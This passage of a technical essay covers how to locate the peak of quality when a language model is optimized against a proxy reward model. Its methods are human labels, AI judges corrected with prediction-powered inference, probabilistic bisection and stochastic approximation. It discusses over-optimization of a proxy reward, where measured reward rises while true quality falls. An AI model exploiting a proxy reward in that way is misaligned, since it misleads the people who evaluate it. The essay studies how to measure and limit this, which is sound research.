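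Studies with human judges used far fewer labels. Stiennon and colleagues published label counts for comparisons between human-written summaries and those of three models trained against the early reward model used for their rise-and-fall curve. The three models received 981, 215 and 208 labels. With 208 labels, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in quality but too large to locate a peak.

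Dubois and colleagues provide a second human-judged curve. They trained a reward model on human preferences, optimized a 7-billion-parameter language model against it, and asked crowdworkers to compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Quality rose and then fell under reinforcement learning, best-of-n, and expert iteration, which trains the model on its own best-of-n answers. The best n was around 16, and reinforcement learning did best after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run.

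Each evaluation used 805 instructions and cost $242, or about 30 cents per label. The researchers list nine optimized settings trained on human preferences, three for each method. If people judged all nine on the full set, the curves required about 7,200 labels. The standard error was about 1.7 points per setting, so two settings had to differ by about 7 points for 80% power. With 805 labels per setting in the invented example, n = 4 would look better than n = 34 about one time in ten. At 30 cents a label, the six-setting plan would cost about $3,200 and a one-point head-to-head comparison about $5,900.

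Dubois and colleagues also found that noisy labels can help cause the decline in quality. They repeated the experiment with AI models in place of crowdworkers. When the simulated labels were consistent, quality under best-of-n kept rising with n. Quality fell only when they randomly flipped 25% of the labels before training the reward model; flipping 17.5% was not enough. Disagreement among people can therefore make a proxy easier to over-optimize and the damage harder to measure.

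### Stretching human labels with an AI judge

An AI judge can compare thousands of answers for the price of a few human labels, but its verdicts are biased. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that is right 85% of the time can still misstate a system's score by up to 15 points in either direction. In the invented example, only 3.2 points separate a good choice from a bad one.

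Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge. Let h be a person's verdict on a pair of answers and g the AI judge's verdict, each 0 or 1. People and the AI judge both label m pairs, and the AI judge alone labels another M. The estimate of the human preference rate is

(average of g over the M pairs) + (average of h − g over the m pairs).

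Suppose the AI judge prefers the optimized answer in 66% of 20,000 pairs. On 1,000 further pairs it does so 65% of the time, while people do so 62% of the time. The estimate is 66 − 3 = 63%. The judge's bias cancels on average, whatever its size, and the variance is

Var(g)/M + Var(h − g)/m.

AI verdicts are cheap, so a team can make M large and the first term small. The second term is small only if the judge usually agrees with people. With a poor judge it can exceed the variance of the human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the condition for a gain when M is large: Var(g) must be less than twice the covariance of h and g. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic dealt with this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the AI verdicts an adjustable weight, which falls to zero if they are useless. With the best weight, the variance becomes

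(σ²/m) × [1 − ρ²M/(m + M)],

where ρ is the correlation between human and AI verdicts. For large M, the team needs only 1 − ρ² times as many human labels. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that most of the gain arrives by the time there are 10 to 20 AI-only items for each human label.

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better when verdicts are binary and the team picks its labelled items at random. They also found that the saving is at most a factor of two if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. The judge then makes as many errors as the system. At best, it flags every failure and an equal number of correct answers, which gives ρ² = 0.44 and a saving of a factor of 1.8. If the judge makes only a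 fraction ε as many errors as the system, the limit rises to 2/ε.

In tests with models from 2023 and 2024, the saving was usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express uncertainty increased the saving a little, and the factor then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model 5% less accurate than itself. When GPT-4 predicted experts' preferences between chatbot answers, the factor approached two in some cases but never reached it.

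Human disagreement over preference labels limits how well any judge can predict them. Even a perfect judge could know only the chance pᵢ that a random person prefers the first answer, not which person will do the labelling. Variation in pᵢ accounts for a share 2A − 1 of the variance, where A is the agreement rate, so ρ² cannot exceed that share. With 72% agreement and a nearly even split, the limit is 0.44. At that limit, the six-setting plan would need a little over 1,000 labels per setting instead of 1,800. A judge that matched individual labels only 65% of the time would have a correlation of about 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30 and would save 9% of the labels.

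*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies the weighted correction to preference rates, and proposes fine-tuning the judge on human labels from earlier comparisons to raise ρ. Chen and colleagues show that a judge can do well on other measures of accuracy and still barely reduce the number of human labels. In one of their medical examples, an image model ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 83% of the time. But only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, ρ² was below 0.05, and the number of expert labels fell only from 1,334 to 1,296. A team that wants to count rare harmful answers may face the same difficulty. A team with a small sample of human labels can also overestimate how much the judge helps. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that when a team chooses the weight and estimates the variance from the same labels, the estimated variance is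 always below that of human labels alone, even if the judge contributes nothing.

A team would need even fewer human labels if it could measure the judge's errors once and apply the correction at every setting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate how often a judge is right about good outcomes and how often it is right about bad ones, then corrects the judge's average verdict. For some combinations of these two rates, the corrected average is more precise than direct human evaluation with the same number of labels. But reusing the rates across settings is risky, because stronger optimization changes the answers and may exploit weaknesses that the judge shares with the proxy.

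A small drop in the judge's accuracy can mislead the team. Suppose the judge recognizes 80% of the cases in which people prefer the optimized answer and 80% of those in which they don't. At d = 2.4 the true preference rate is 59.6%. If the second figure has fallen to 75% there, the judge will favour the optimized answer in 0.80 × 59.6 + 0.25 × 40.4 = 57.8% of pairs. The correction based on the original 80% figures then gives (57.8 − 20)/0.6 = 63.0%, slightly above the true peak of 62.8%. Only new human labels at d = 2.4 would expose the error. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that a biased judge's comparisons cannot by themselves separate quality from features such as elaborate presentation, although a few trusted labels can test whether a proposed correction is sound.

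Most forms of prediction-powered inference also assume that the choice of what to label does not depend on earlier results. The six-setting plan meets this condition, but a search that uses each result to choose the next setting does not. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes the assumption for rankings of language models, where a team may use earlier human preferences to choose which two models to compare next.

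## Probabilistic bisection: asking which side the peak is on

The six-setting plan uses as many labels on a clearly poor setting as on the best one. A team can avoid this by asking only whether the peak lies above or below a given strength. It picks a midpoint, shows labellers one answer from a weaker setting and one from a stronger setting, equally far from the midpoint, and asks which is better. True quality rises up to the peak and falls after it, so a preference for the stronger setting suggests that the peak is above the midpoint. If every label pointed to the correct side of the peak, two labels would narrow the range in the invented example from 2.4 to 0.6. But a single label is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip, so the team needs a rule for combining them.

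### Horstein's algorithm

Horstein devised such a rule in 1963 for a communication problem that *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes. A sender wants to transmit a number over a channel that corrupts some of the bits. The sender can see what the receiver gets, and keeps reporting whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current beliefs. In the search for a peak, the labellers take the place of the channel.

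1. The team starts with a probability distribution for the location of the peak. If it knows nothing, it spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 2.4.
2. It finds the median of the distribution and collects one label about that point.
3. If the label points above the median, the team multiplies the probability density above the median by 2p and the density below it by 2(1 − p), where p is the chance that a label points the right way. If the label points below, it swaps the two factors.
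4. It returns to step 2 with the new distribution.

The factors come from Bayes' rule. Half the probability lies on each side of the median, so the two possible labels are equally likely beforehand. If the peak is above the median, the label is "above" with probability p, and dividing p by one half gives 2p.

The R implementation described in RDocumentation's *PBA* uses p = 0.6 by default, so the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. If the first label, at 1.2, indicates that the peak is higher, the range above 1.2 then holds 60% of the probability and the median moves to 1.4. If a second label, at 1.4, also indicates a higher peak, the median moves to 1.57. If a third, at 1.57, indicates a lower peak, the median moves back to 1.43.

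| Location of the peak | At the start | After label 1 | After label 2 | After label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.2 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | 8.3% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 1.4 to 1.57 | 6.9% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 1.57 to 2.4 | 34.7% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

No region ever drops to zero, so later labels can correct an early mistake.

### The information in one label

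One bit is the information in a reply to a yes-or-no question when both replies are equally likely beforehand. A label at the median meets that condition, but some of its variation is noise. Even if the team knew where the peak was, it could not predict the label perfectly, and the remaining uncertainty would be H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The label therefore provides 1 − H(p) bits about the location of the peak. With x = p − ½, this equals

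(½ + x) log₂(1 + 2x) + (½ − x) log₂(1 − 2x).

For small x, the natural logarithm of 1 + 2x is about 2x − 2x². Substituting this and the matching expression for 1 − 2x gives 2x²/ln 2, or about 2.9(p − ½)² bits. Gretta and Price (2023) use the same approximation in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*. If p stays constant, N labels remove N times this much uncertainty, according to *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (2016). Asking at the median also reduces the variance of the estimate as much as any single question can, but this does not prove that it gives the smallest variance after a series of questions.

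In the invented example, a team could test which side of the midpoint, 1.2, the peak is on by comparing d = 0.4 with d = 2.0. People prefer these settings to the original model 55.6% and 62.0% of the time, respectively, so a label comparing the two directly is correct with a probability of about 0.564. Each label provides 2.9 × 0.064² ≈ 0.012 bits, so one bit takes about 85 labels.

If the team keeps asking about 1.2 until the majority has a 95% chance of being right, it needs 1.645² × 0.25/0.064² ≈ 165 labels. (The multiplier is 1.645, not 1.96, because only an error in one direction matters.) A 95% answer provides 0.71 bits, but the same labels could have provided 1.9 bits if the team had moved to the new median after each one and p had stayed the same. Once the team strongly suspects that the peak is above 1.2, another label about 1.2 mostly confirms what it already believes.

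### Why a fixed p fails near the peak

In practice, p varies with c, the distance from the midpoint of the two settings being compared to the peak. For settings 1.6 apart, p is 0.5 + 0.16c. When the midpoint is at the peak, p is one half and the labels are uninformative, but an algorithm that assumes a fixed p still treats them as evidence.

Suppose a team assumes p = 0.564 and collects 1,000 labels about a midpoint that happens to be the peak. Chance alone often produces a split as uneven as 516 to 484. Bayes' rule with the wrong p then multiplies the odds that the peak is on the side with more labels by (0.564/0.436)³², or nearly 4,000. Gretta and Price calculate that an uninformative label can, on average, reduce the log probability at the true location by about as much as an informative label raises it.

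Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, keep Horstein's update but apply it to a more reliable signal. At each median, the team collects labels about the same point, counting +1 for each label that points above and −1 for each that points below. After m labels the total is S_m. The team stops as soon as

|S_m| ≥ √(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)),

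and takes the sign of the total as the direction of the peak. It then makes one update with a fixed p below 1 − γ/2.

Statisticians call this a test of power one, because it eventually stops with probability one if labellers have any preference. If they have none, the probability that it ever stops is at most γ. If they have one, the probability of a wrong direction is at most half that bound, so the signal is right with probability at least 1 − γ/2. The boundary has to rise faster than √m because the running total of fair coin flips eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √m.

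With γ = 0.1, the test can stop after ten labels at the earliest, and only if all ten agree. For the comparison of 0.4 with 2.0, it typically stops after about 1,140 labels, when the split is around 643 to 497. A test of fixed size needs only 165 labels for the same 95% guarantee, but the team would have to know p to choose that size, and it could not stop early or continue depending on the results.

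### How fast the search closes in

Frazier and colleagues prove that the median's distance from the peak shrinks geometrically with the number of points tested, eventually staying below e^(−rn) after n points for some constant r > 0. But tests nearer the peak need more labels. If p − ½ is proportional to the distance from the peak, halving that distance roughly quadruples the labels a test needs. The last few tests then use most of the total of T labels, and the distance shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

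Their theorem gives an error of order T^(−1/2+ε) for any ε between 0 and ½. It applies to a weighted average of all the tested points, with more weight on points where the test took longer, since a long test suggests that the peak is near. The medians converge more slowly than T^(−1/2). *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) gives a lower bound with similar growth in the number of queries. If answers are only 1/(8M) better than a coin flip, finding the right one of M positions takes at least on the order of M² log M queries.

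If a midpoint falls exactly on the peak, the test may never stop. The theorems exclude this case. In practice, a team would limit the number of labels, and reaching the limit would usually mean that the midpoint was already a good setting.

*The Root Finding Problem Revisited* (Yu, Banerjee and Ritov, 2025) uses power-one tests without a probability distribution over the peak's location, and discards half of the range after each test. The test boundary rises from one test to the next, so that all the decisions are jointly correct with a probability the team chooses. The team can therefore stop at any time and report the remaining range as a valid confidence interval. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in location falls as T^(−1/2) when the strength of preference is proportional to the distance from the peak, and the team does not need to know the slope. The error would fall faster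 than any power of T if labellers' preference switched abruptly from one setting to the other, but that would require a sudden jump in quality, because on a continuous curve, even one with a sharp corner at the peak, the preference fades to zero as the midpoint nears the place where the preference changes direction.

These guarantees require many labels in a short search. For 95% confidence that all its decisions are correct, the method of Yu and colleagues would need about 8,900 labels for the first question in the invented example. It has advantages in long searches, where a team doesn't know how small the differences will become.

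### Estimating p during the search

*Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (Rodriguez and Ludkovski, 2017) estimates p at each point from a batch of labels and uses the estimate in the update. The simplest estimate is the majority's share, which is too high near the peak because a majority can't be smaller than one half. With 250 labels and no real preference, it averages about 52.5%. This makes the search overconfident near the peak, where labels are least informative.

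Rodriguez and Ludkovski also don't limit their questions to the median, because a label at the peak gives no information and the most informative points lie some way to either side. One of their best rules picks the next point at random from the current probability distribution over the peak's location.

They tested their methods on a simulated straight line that crosses zero, with 20,000 noisy queries per search. With batches of 250 or 500, the random rule and the majority's share gave an average error of about 0.25% of the range. A version with power-one tests had an error roughly three to five times as large, because it typically had enough queries to test only six or nine points. Its tests took 692 queries on average when p was 0.55 and 4,951 when p was 0.52, even though they used measured values, which carry more information than votes.

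The reported certainty was much less trustworthy than the estimate. The 95% intervals from the random rule contained the true crossing point only 7% of the time with batches of 250 and 30% with batches of 500. A team could use this method to choose a setting, but should collect separate labels to measure how good it is.

### Noisy binary search

Computer scientists study a version of the problem in which the search chooses from a list. Gretta and Price imagine M coins in a row, with the chance of heads rising from left to right. The task is to find where that chance crosses a target, such as one half. Any place where the chance is within ε of the target is acceptable, which suits a team that can accept a small shortfall.

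Their algorithm starts with Horstein's updates and a fixed p of ½ + ε. Near the target the updates are wrong, for the reason given above, and the median moves around, but among coins that are good enough. Gretta and Price prove that a fixed share of the points visited will be acceptable, so the algorithm sorts those points, picks a few at regular intervals, and tests them. To a first approximation, it needs log₂ M/(1 − H(½ + ε)) flips, and no algorithm can reliably use fewer in the worst case.

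The algorithm is only modestly better than ordinary binary search with repeated questions. In simulations with ε = 0.1, repetition needed 2.3 times as many flips for a billion coins, and the algorithm was better only with more than about 1,000 coins. With two earlier algorithms by Karp and Kleinberg, the number of flips grows more slowly with the number of coins than it does with repetition, but Gretta and Price estimate that the more efficient of the two would need fewer flips than repetition only with more than 10^(10^11) coins. A team choosing n has few settings that labellers could tell apart, so it would lose little by repeating simple questions.

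Repeating a check helps only if the errors are reasonably independent. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) studies searches in which past errors can predict later ones, so the error rate of a single check doesn't determine how reliable many checks are. A team would have this problem if it reused the same few prompts for every label.

### Two questions in the invented example

A team that accepts a loss of one percentage point needs a setting within 0.45 of the peak, so it can narrow the range containing the peak to less than 0.9 and choose the middle. Suppose it uses 200 labels for each question and always compares settings 1.6 apart, because people's preferences are clearer between settings that are further apart.

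The first question compares 0.4 with 2.0, and the majority has about a 97% chance of correctly placing the peak above 1.2. The middle of the remaining range is 1.8, but a pair centred there and 1.6 apart would extend beyond 2.4. The team therefore compares 0.8 with 2.4, whose midpoint is 1.6. The peak is also at 1.6, so the two settings are equally good and each is equally likely to win the majority. The team then chooses 2.0 if the majority prefers 2.4, losing 0.8 points, or 1.4 if it prefers 0.8, losing 0.2 points. In both cases, 400 labels are enough to keep the loss under a point.

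Other peak positions are harder for this plan. If the peak were at 1.4, the same plan would have a 15% chance of choosing 2.0 and losing 1.8 points. The six-setting plan had a 12% chance of a loss that large with 11,000 labels. Reducing the risk to 5% would take about 640 labels per question, or 1,300 in all, compared with 20,000 for the six settings. With the peak at 1.5, two questions with 200 labels each would miss the one-point target 38% of the time, although the loss in those cases would be only 1.25 points.

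Some of the saving comes from comparing settings with each other instead of with a baseline. The rest comes from asking fewer, wider questions and from assuming the curve is symmetric.

### Lopsided curves and narrower comparisons

Frazier and colleagues assume that at every point other than the target, a label is more likely to point toward the target than away from it. Comparing two settings is guaranteed to meet this assumption only if both lie on the same side of the peak. When the peak is between them, which setting evaluators prefer also depends on how quickly quality falls on each side.

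Suppose the curve in the example fell four times as steeply above the peak, as 0.628 − 0.20(d − 1.6)². If labellers compared two settings 1.6 apart, they would be indifferent when the midpoint between the settings was 1.33. For midpoints between 1.33 and 1.6, they would prefer the weaker setting even though the peak is above the midpoint. The search would therefore settle at 1.33 and lose 0.36 points, and more labels would only make the team more confident in the wrong location.

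A sudden collapse would do more damage. If every setting above 1.6 were worse than the original model, the stronger setting would lose the comparison whenever the midpoint was above 0.8. The search would then settle at 0.8, giving up 3.2 points.

A team can protect itself by drawing a weaker conclusion from each comparison. If people prefer 2.0 to 0.4, any single-peaked curve must peak above 0.4. A search based only on such conclusions might begin by comparing 0.8 with 1.6. On the original curve these differ by 3.2 points, so a 95% answer takes about 660 labels, and it rules out only a third of the range.

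Another remedy is to bring the two settings closer together as the search proceeds. On the lopsided curve, the error in location is one sixth of the spacing, so closer settings reduce the error, but they are also harder to tell apart. Let e be the largest acceptable distance from the peak, and suppose the team compares settings 2e apart. When the midpoint is e away from the peak, one setting is at the peak and the other is 2e from it. On the original curve, they differ by 0.05(2e)² = 0.2e², which is four times the acceptable shortfall, s. A 95% answer therefore takes 0.676/(4s)² labels.

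| Acceptable shortfall, in points | Acceptable distance from the peak | Labels with settings 2e apart | Labels with settings 1.6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 420 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 42,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 4.2 million | 13,000 |

These figures cover only the last question of a search. When the spacing shrinks with the error, cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes a hundred times as many labels. With a constant spacing of 1.6 it takes only ten times as many, but on the lopsided curve no number of labels would bring the shortfall below 0.36 points. If the curve is smooth, the bias falls with the square of the spacing, so the spacing can shrink more slowly than the error. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz method of stochastic approximation uses this.

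## Stochastic approximation: stepping uphill on noisy differences

In stochastic approximation, a team adjusts the strength after every label instead of collecting labels at one midpoint until the answer is clear. At strength d, the team compares d − c with d + c, moves up a little if the labeller prefers the stronger setting, and moves down a little otherwise. These steps lead toward the peak on average, and the team shrinks them over time so that the noise averages out. The team has to choose the step sizes in advance, and a poor choice can make the search almost useless.

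### Finding a zero

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, started with a simpler problem. An experimenter sets a level x and observes a noisy response y, whose average rises with x. The aim is to find the level at which the average response equals a target α. After each response the experimenter applies

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ),

so a response above the target lowers the level and a response below it raises the level. The method also works with yes-or-no responses. In a drug trial, for example, α = ½ leads to the dose at which half the subjects respond.

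The step sizes aₙ have to satisfy two conditions:

- Σ aₙ = ∞. Otherwise a search that begins too far away would stop short of the target.
- Σ aₙ² < ∞. This limits the total variance that noise can add.

Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit while the sum of the squares is π²/6. Robbins and Monro proved that, with steps of this order and bounded responses, the expected squared error goes to zero if the average response never falls as x increases and has a positive slope at the target.

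### From a zero to a maximum

At the peak of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so a team could apply the same rule to the slope of f. Labellers can't report a slope, but they can compare two settings. In 1952 Kiefer and Wolfowitz therefore replaced the slope with a difference:

dₙ₊₁ = dₙ + aₙ [Y(dₙ + cₙ) − Y(dₙ − cₙ)]/(2cₙ),

where Y(d) is a noisy measurement of quality at d. A head-to-head label can stand in for the whole difference in brackets. It counts as +½ if the labeller prefers the stronger setting and −½ if the labeller prefers the weaker one.

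Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved convergence under four conditions: cₙ → 0, Σ aₙ = ∞, Σ aₙ²/cₙ² < ∞ and Σ aₙcₙ < ∞. The third is stricter than its counterpart in the Robbins–Monro method because dividing by a small c magnifies the noise. Blum showed in 1954 that the fourth is unnecessary. Broadie, Cicek and Zeevi, in *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, showed that the expected squared error can go to zero even when the third fails, though convergence can be extremely slow. In their example, with aₙ = 1/n and cₙ = √(log(n + 1)/n), the squared error falls as 1/log n, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

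These proofs assume that the curve has a single peak and that its slope grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the peak, which rules out long flat stretches elsewhere. Kiefer and Wolfowitz pointed out that the slope condition only needs to hold on an interval containing the peak, provided the search stays inside it. If a step would put either test setting outside the interval, the team instead moves to the nearest point that keeps both inside.

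### How far apart to place the two settings

As in bisection, a wide spacing gives clearer labels but can put the balance point in the wrong place. For a smooth curve, a Taylor expansion gives

[f(d + c) − f(d − c)]/(2c) ≈ f′(d) + c²f‴(d)/6.

Let A be the curvature at the peak, so that the slope nearby is −A(d − d*). The right-hand side is then zero at a distance of about c²f‴/(6A) from the peak. That is the bias. If one label has variance σ², the slope estimate from it has variance σ²/(4c²), and with the best step sizes T labels locate the balance point with variance σ²/(4A²c²T). Adding the squared bias gives

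expected squared error ≈ (c²f‴/6A)² + σ²/(4A²c²T).

The first term grows as c⁴ and the second falls as 1/c². They stay in balance if c shrinks as T^(−1/6), and the error in location then shrinks as T^(−1/3). If the curve has only two derivatives, the bias may be proportional to c, in which case the best c and the error both shrink as T^(−1/4). The shortfall is proportional to the square of the error in location.

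| Curve near the peak | Best spacing | Error in location | Shortfall | Labels needed to cut the shortfall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two derivatives | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Three derivatives | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/3) | T^(−2/3) | 32 times as many |
| Parabola | constant | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1) | 10 times as many |

Broadie and colleagues prove bounds with all three rates. The slowest rate applies to the lopsided curve, which falls four times as steeply above its peak as below it. The bias for this curve is c/3, and the estimated slope changes by 0.2 per unit of d near the balance point. The squared error is therefore about c²/9 + 1.56/(c²T). With 1,000 labels, the best c is 0.34 and the typical error is 0.16. Halving that error takes 16,000 labels and a c of 0.17.

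The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are much easier to search. Their best-of-n formula is a parabola, so no spacing causes bias. For their reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d), the bias is c²/(6d*). Even if c is half of d*, the search settles only about 4% above the peak and loses less than 0.1% of the available gain. A team that trusts these formulas should keep the spacing wide and constant, although a sudden collapse beyond the peak would still mislead the team.

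With constant spacing, the search is again the Robbins–Monro method. It looks for the midpoint where the stronger setting wins half the time, and its error around that point falls as T^(−1/2). Frazier and colleagues conjecture that their version of bisection is slower by only a factor of ln T.

### One label per step in the invented example

The step size is a/n, where the constant a is called the gain. In the invented example, a label averages −0.2c(d − 1.6), and dividing by 2c gives a slope of −0.1(d − 1.6). The curvature A is therefore 0.1, and the best gain is 1/A = 10.

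With this gain, d plus ten times the slope estimate is on average exactly 1.6. Each label thus supplies a guess at the location of the peak, and the update

dₙ₊₁ = (1 − 1/n)dₙ + (1/n)(dₙ + 10 × slope estimate)

is the running average of those guesses. They are very poor guesses. A label's standard deviation is ½, so a guess has a standard deviation of 10 × ½/(2c) = 2.5/c, which is 6.25 when c = 0.4. The whole range is only 2.4 wide. After T labels the standard deviation of the average is 2.5/(c√T).

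For a shortfall under one percentage point with 95% confidence, 1.96 standard deviations must fit within 0.447:

T = (1.96 × 2.5/0.447c)² ≈ 120/c².

This gives about 750 labels for c = 0.4 and 190 for c = 0.8.

Both figures assume that the error is normally distributed, which is exactly true only in the limit. *Quantifying Normality* (2026) derives how fast stochastic approximation approaches that limit. Here the estimate is essentially an average of hundreds of bounded values, so the normal approximation should be good. The bounds on d matter more. When c = 0.4, d has to stay between 0.4 and 2.0, and each of the first three labels moves it to one of those bounds. When c = 0.8, d has to stay between 0.8 and 1.6, and the peak happens to be at exactly 1.6. If the peak were above 2.05, the search couldn't get within a point of it.

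### A gain nobody knows in advance

Suppose the team chooses a = 1, the most obvious value. On average, step n multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 − 0.1/n, and the product of these factors over 1,000 labels is 0.47. A search that starts at d = 0.4 therefore reaches about 1.04 on average, which is still 1.6 points below the peak. Halving the remaining distance would take about a thousand times as many labels. The average position would come within a point of the peak only after about 10,000 labels, and individual searches would still vary widely around that average.

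In general, the initial error shrinks as T^(−a/10), while the noise can't shrink faster than T^(−1/2). A gain below 5 therefore makes the search converge more slowly than T^(−1/2). Above 5, the variance of the location is a²/[16c²T(0.2a − 1)]. With c = 0.4, the number of labels needed rises from 750 to 1,000 at a = 20, 1,700 at a = 40 and about 3,900 at a = 100. A team that has to guess the gain should guess high, because a gain four times too large needs only a little more than twice the labels, whereas a gain four times too small slows the rate of convergence, so that halving the error takes 16 times as many labels instead of 4.

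The best gain depends on the curvature, which the team would know only if it had already measured the curve. Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, give a noiseless example, a parabola twice as sharply curved as the one here. The search reaches the optimum in one step with the right gain, 5, but with a gain of 1 it still has more than 1% of its initial error after a billion steps. Hashemi and Pasupathy (2012) write that the prevailing opinion after six decades of research is that a good sequence of steps is difficult to choose.

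### Averaging the settings

The best-known remedy, which Ruppert and Polyak proposed independently, is to take longer steps and report the average of all the settings visited. Longer steps, such as a/n^0.7, move the search away from a bad start sooner. They also make it bounce around the peak, but averaging cancels much of this. In the example with a = 1, the average would retain about a fifth of the initial error after 1,000 labels, instead of nearly half.

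Dippon and Renz (1997), in *Weighted Means in Stochastic Approximation of Minima*, proved that the limiting accuracy of the average doesn't depend on a. Its expected squared error is always less than four times that of the ordinary method with the best gain. For a search over one setting, the two errors are equal if each method uses its best spacing. These results hold in the limit of many steps, and a very small gain can still ruin a search of realistic length. When Broadie and colleagues tested averaging on the curve −0.001x², starting 30 units from the peak, the mean squared error fell only from 900 to 679 in 10,000 steps.

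Nemirovski and colleagues give a guarantee for a search of any length. A team fixes the number of labels N in advance, uses the constant step D/(M√N), and reports the average setting. D is the greatest possible distance from the starting point, and M is the root-mean-square size of the slope estimate. If the curve bends downward throughout and the slope estimates are unbiased, the expected shortfall is at most DM/√N.

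Preference labels suit this rule because each has size ½, so M = 1/(4c) whatever the curve. Starting at d = 1.2 with c = 0.4, D is 0.8 and M is 0.625. Guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most one point takes (0.8 × 0.625/0.01)² = 2,500 labels, each of which moves the setting by 0.016. The ordinary method with the best gain would reach the same shortfall in about 195. The team may need up to 13 times as many labels because it doesn't know the curvature. But a step four times too large or too small only doubles the bound on the average shortfall.

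### Adjusting the gain and spacing during the search

A team can also estimate the curvature as it goes and set the gain to its inverse. In the example, it might measure the slope near both ends of the range, at d = 0.4 and d = 2.0, using c = 0.4. It would need about 240 labels before the standard error of the curvature estimate fell to half the curvature, although those labels would also help to locate the peak. According to Dippon and Renz, averaging reaches the same limiting accuracy as such adaptive methods without estimating the curvature.

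Broadie and colleagues use simpler rules to adjust the settings. They initially increase the gain until the first four steps reach the ends of the range. If a later step overshoots the range, they replace a/n with a/(n + b), choosing b just large enough to keep the search within the range. This shrinks the early steps without shrinking the later ones much. If a step at one end points outward, noise must have outweighed the slope, so they double the spacing.

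They compared this version with the ordinary method, using a gain of 1 for the ordinary method and a starting gain of 1 for their own. Every search started 30 units from the peak in a range 100 units wide.

| Difficulty | Curve | Standard deviation of noise | Squared error after 10,000 steps, ordinary | Squared error after 10,000 steps, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain too small | −0.001x² | 0.001 | 833 | 0.005 |
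| Gain too large | −x⁴ | 1 | 15 | 0.08 |
| Spacing too small for the noise | 1000 cos(πx/100) | 1,000 | 814 | 24 |
| None | 1000 cos(πx/100) | 10 | 0.6 | 4 |

On the second curve, the ordinary method jumped between the ends of the range for 9,960 steps before it began to converge. In the last row, where the original gain and spacing were already suitable, the adjustments made the squared error nearly seven times as large.

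Preference labels are a harder case than any of these. In the noisiest test, the standard deviation of one measurement equalled the height of the curve, but the standard deviation of a label is 50 percentage points, about four times the height of the invented curve. The rule for increasing the gain also makes little sense with single labels, because every label moves the setting equally far whether the slope is steep or flat. A team would have to average a batch of labels before each of the early steps. At d = 0.4 with c = 0.4, reducing the standard error to half the slope would take about 110 labels.

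### Applying the method to real systems

Best-of-n suits stochastic approximation because the team can change n after every label by drawing more or fewer answers. At d = 1.6 with c = 0.4, the team would compare n = 10 with n = 147. Best-of-n requires rounding n to a whole number, but soft best-of-n avoids this because it has a continuous setting.

Changing the optimization strength of a trained model is much slower. If the setting is the length of the training run, the team can save checkpoints and move between them. Saving one every 20 steps in the 600-step runs of Yang and colleagues, for example, would provide 30 checkpoints. If the setting is the KL penalty, every new value requires another training run, so a search with 750 separate steps would be infeasible.

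Batches reduce the number of steps. Robbins and Monro already allowed for several observations at one level before each move. With the best gain, ten batches of 75 labels locate the peak as accurately as 750 single labels, because both results are the same kind of average. Batching also cuts the standard deviation of the first move from 6.25 to 0.72. However, each batch compares two settings, so ten batches might still need 20 training runs in a search over KL penalties. Batches also make a low gain more harmful. With a = 1, 74% of the initial error remains after ten steps, compared with 48% after 750 steps.

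Without batches, labellers must work one at a time, because each label determines the next comparison. Frazier and colleagues note that bisection is easier to run in parallel. Successive labels may also be correlated, for instance if the team reuses prompts. *Convergence of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz Algorithm in the Presence of Discontinuities* (Rásonyi and Tikosi, 2023) proves an error of order T^(−1/5) when the dependence between measurements fades over time, even if the measurements jump as the setting changes.

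A team may also want to know how precisely it has located the peak. In *Online Statistical Inference for Stochastic Optimization via Kiefer-Wolfowitz Methods*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2021) give two ways to construct confidence intervals for the averaged search. One requires extra measurements to estimate the curvature. The other uses only the path of the search, but is less accurate in practice when there are many settings. The search may never test the setting it finally selects, so the team again needs separate labels to measure that setting's quality.

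### Several settings at once

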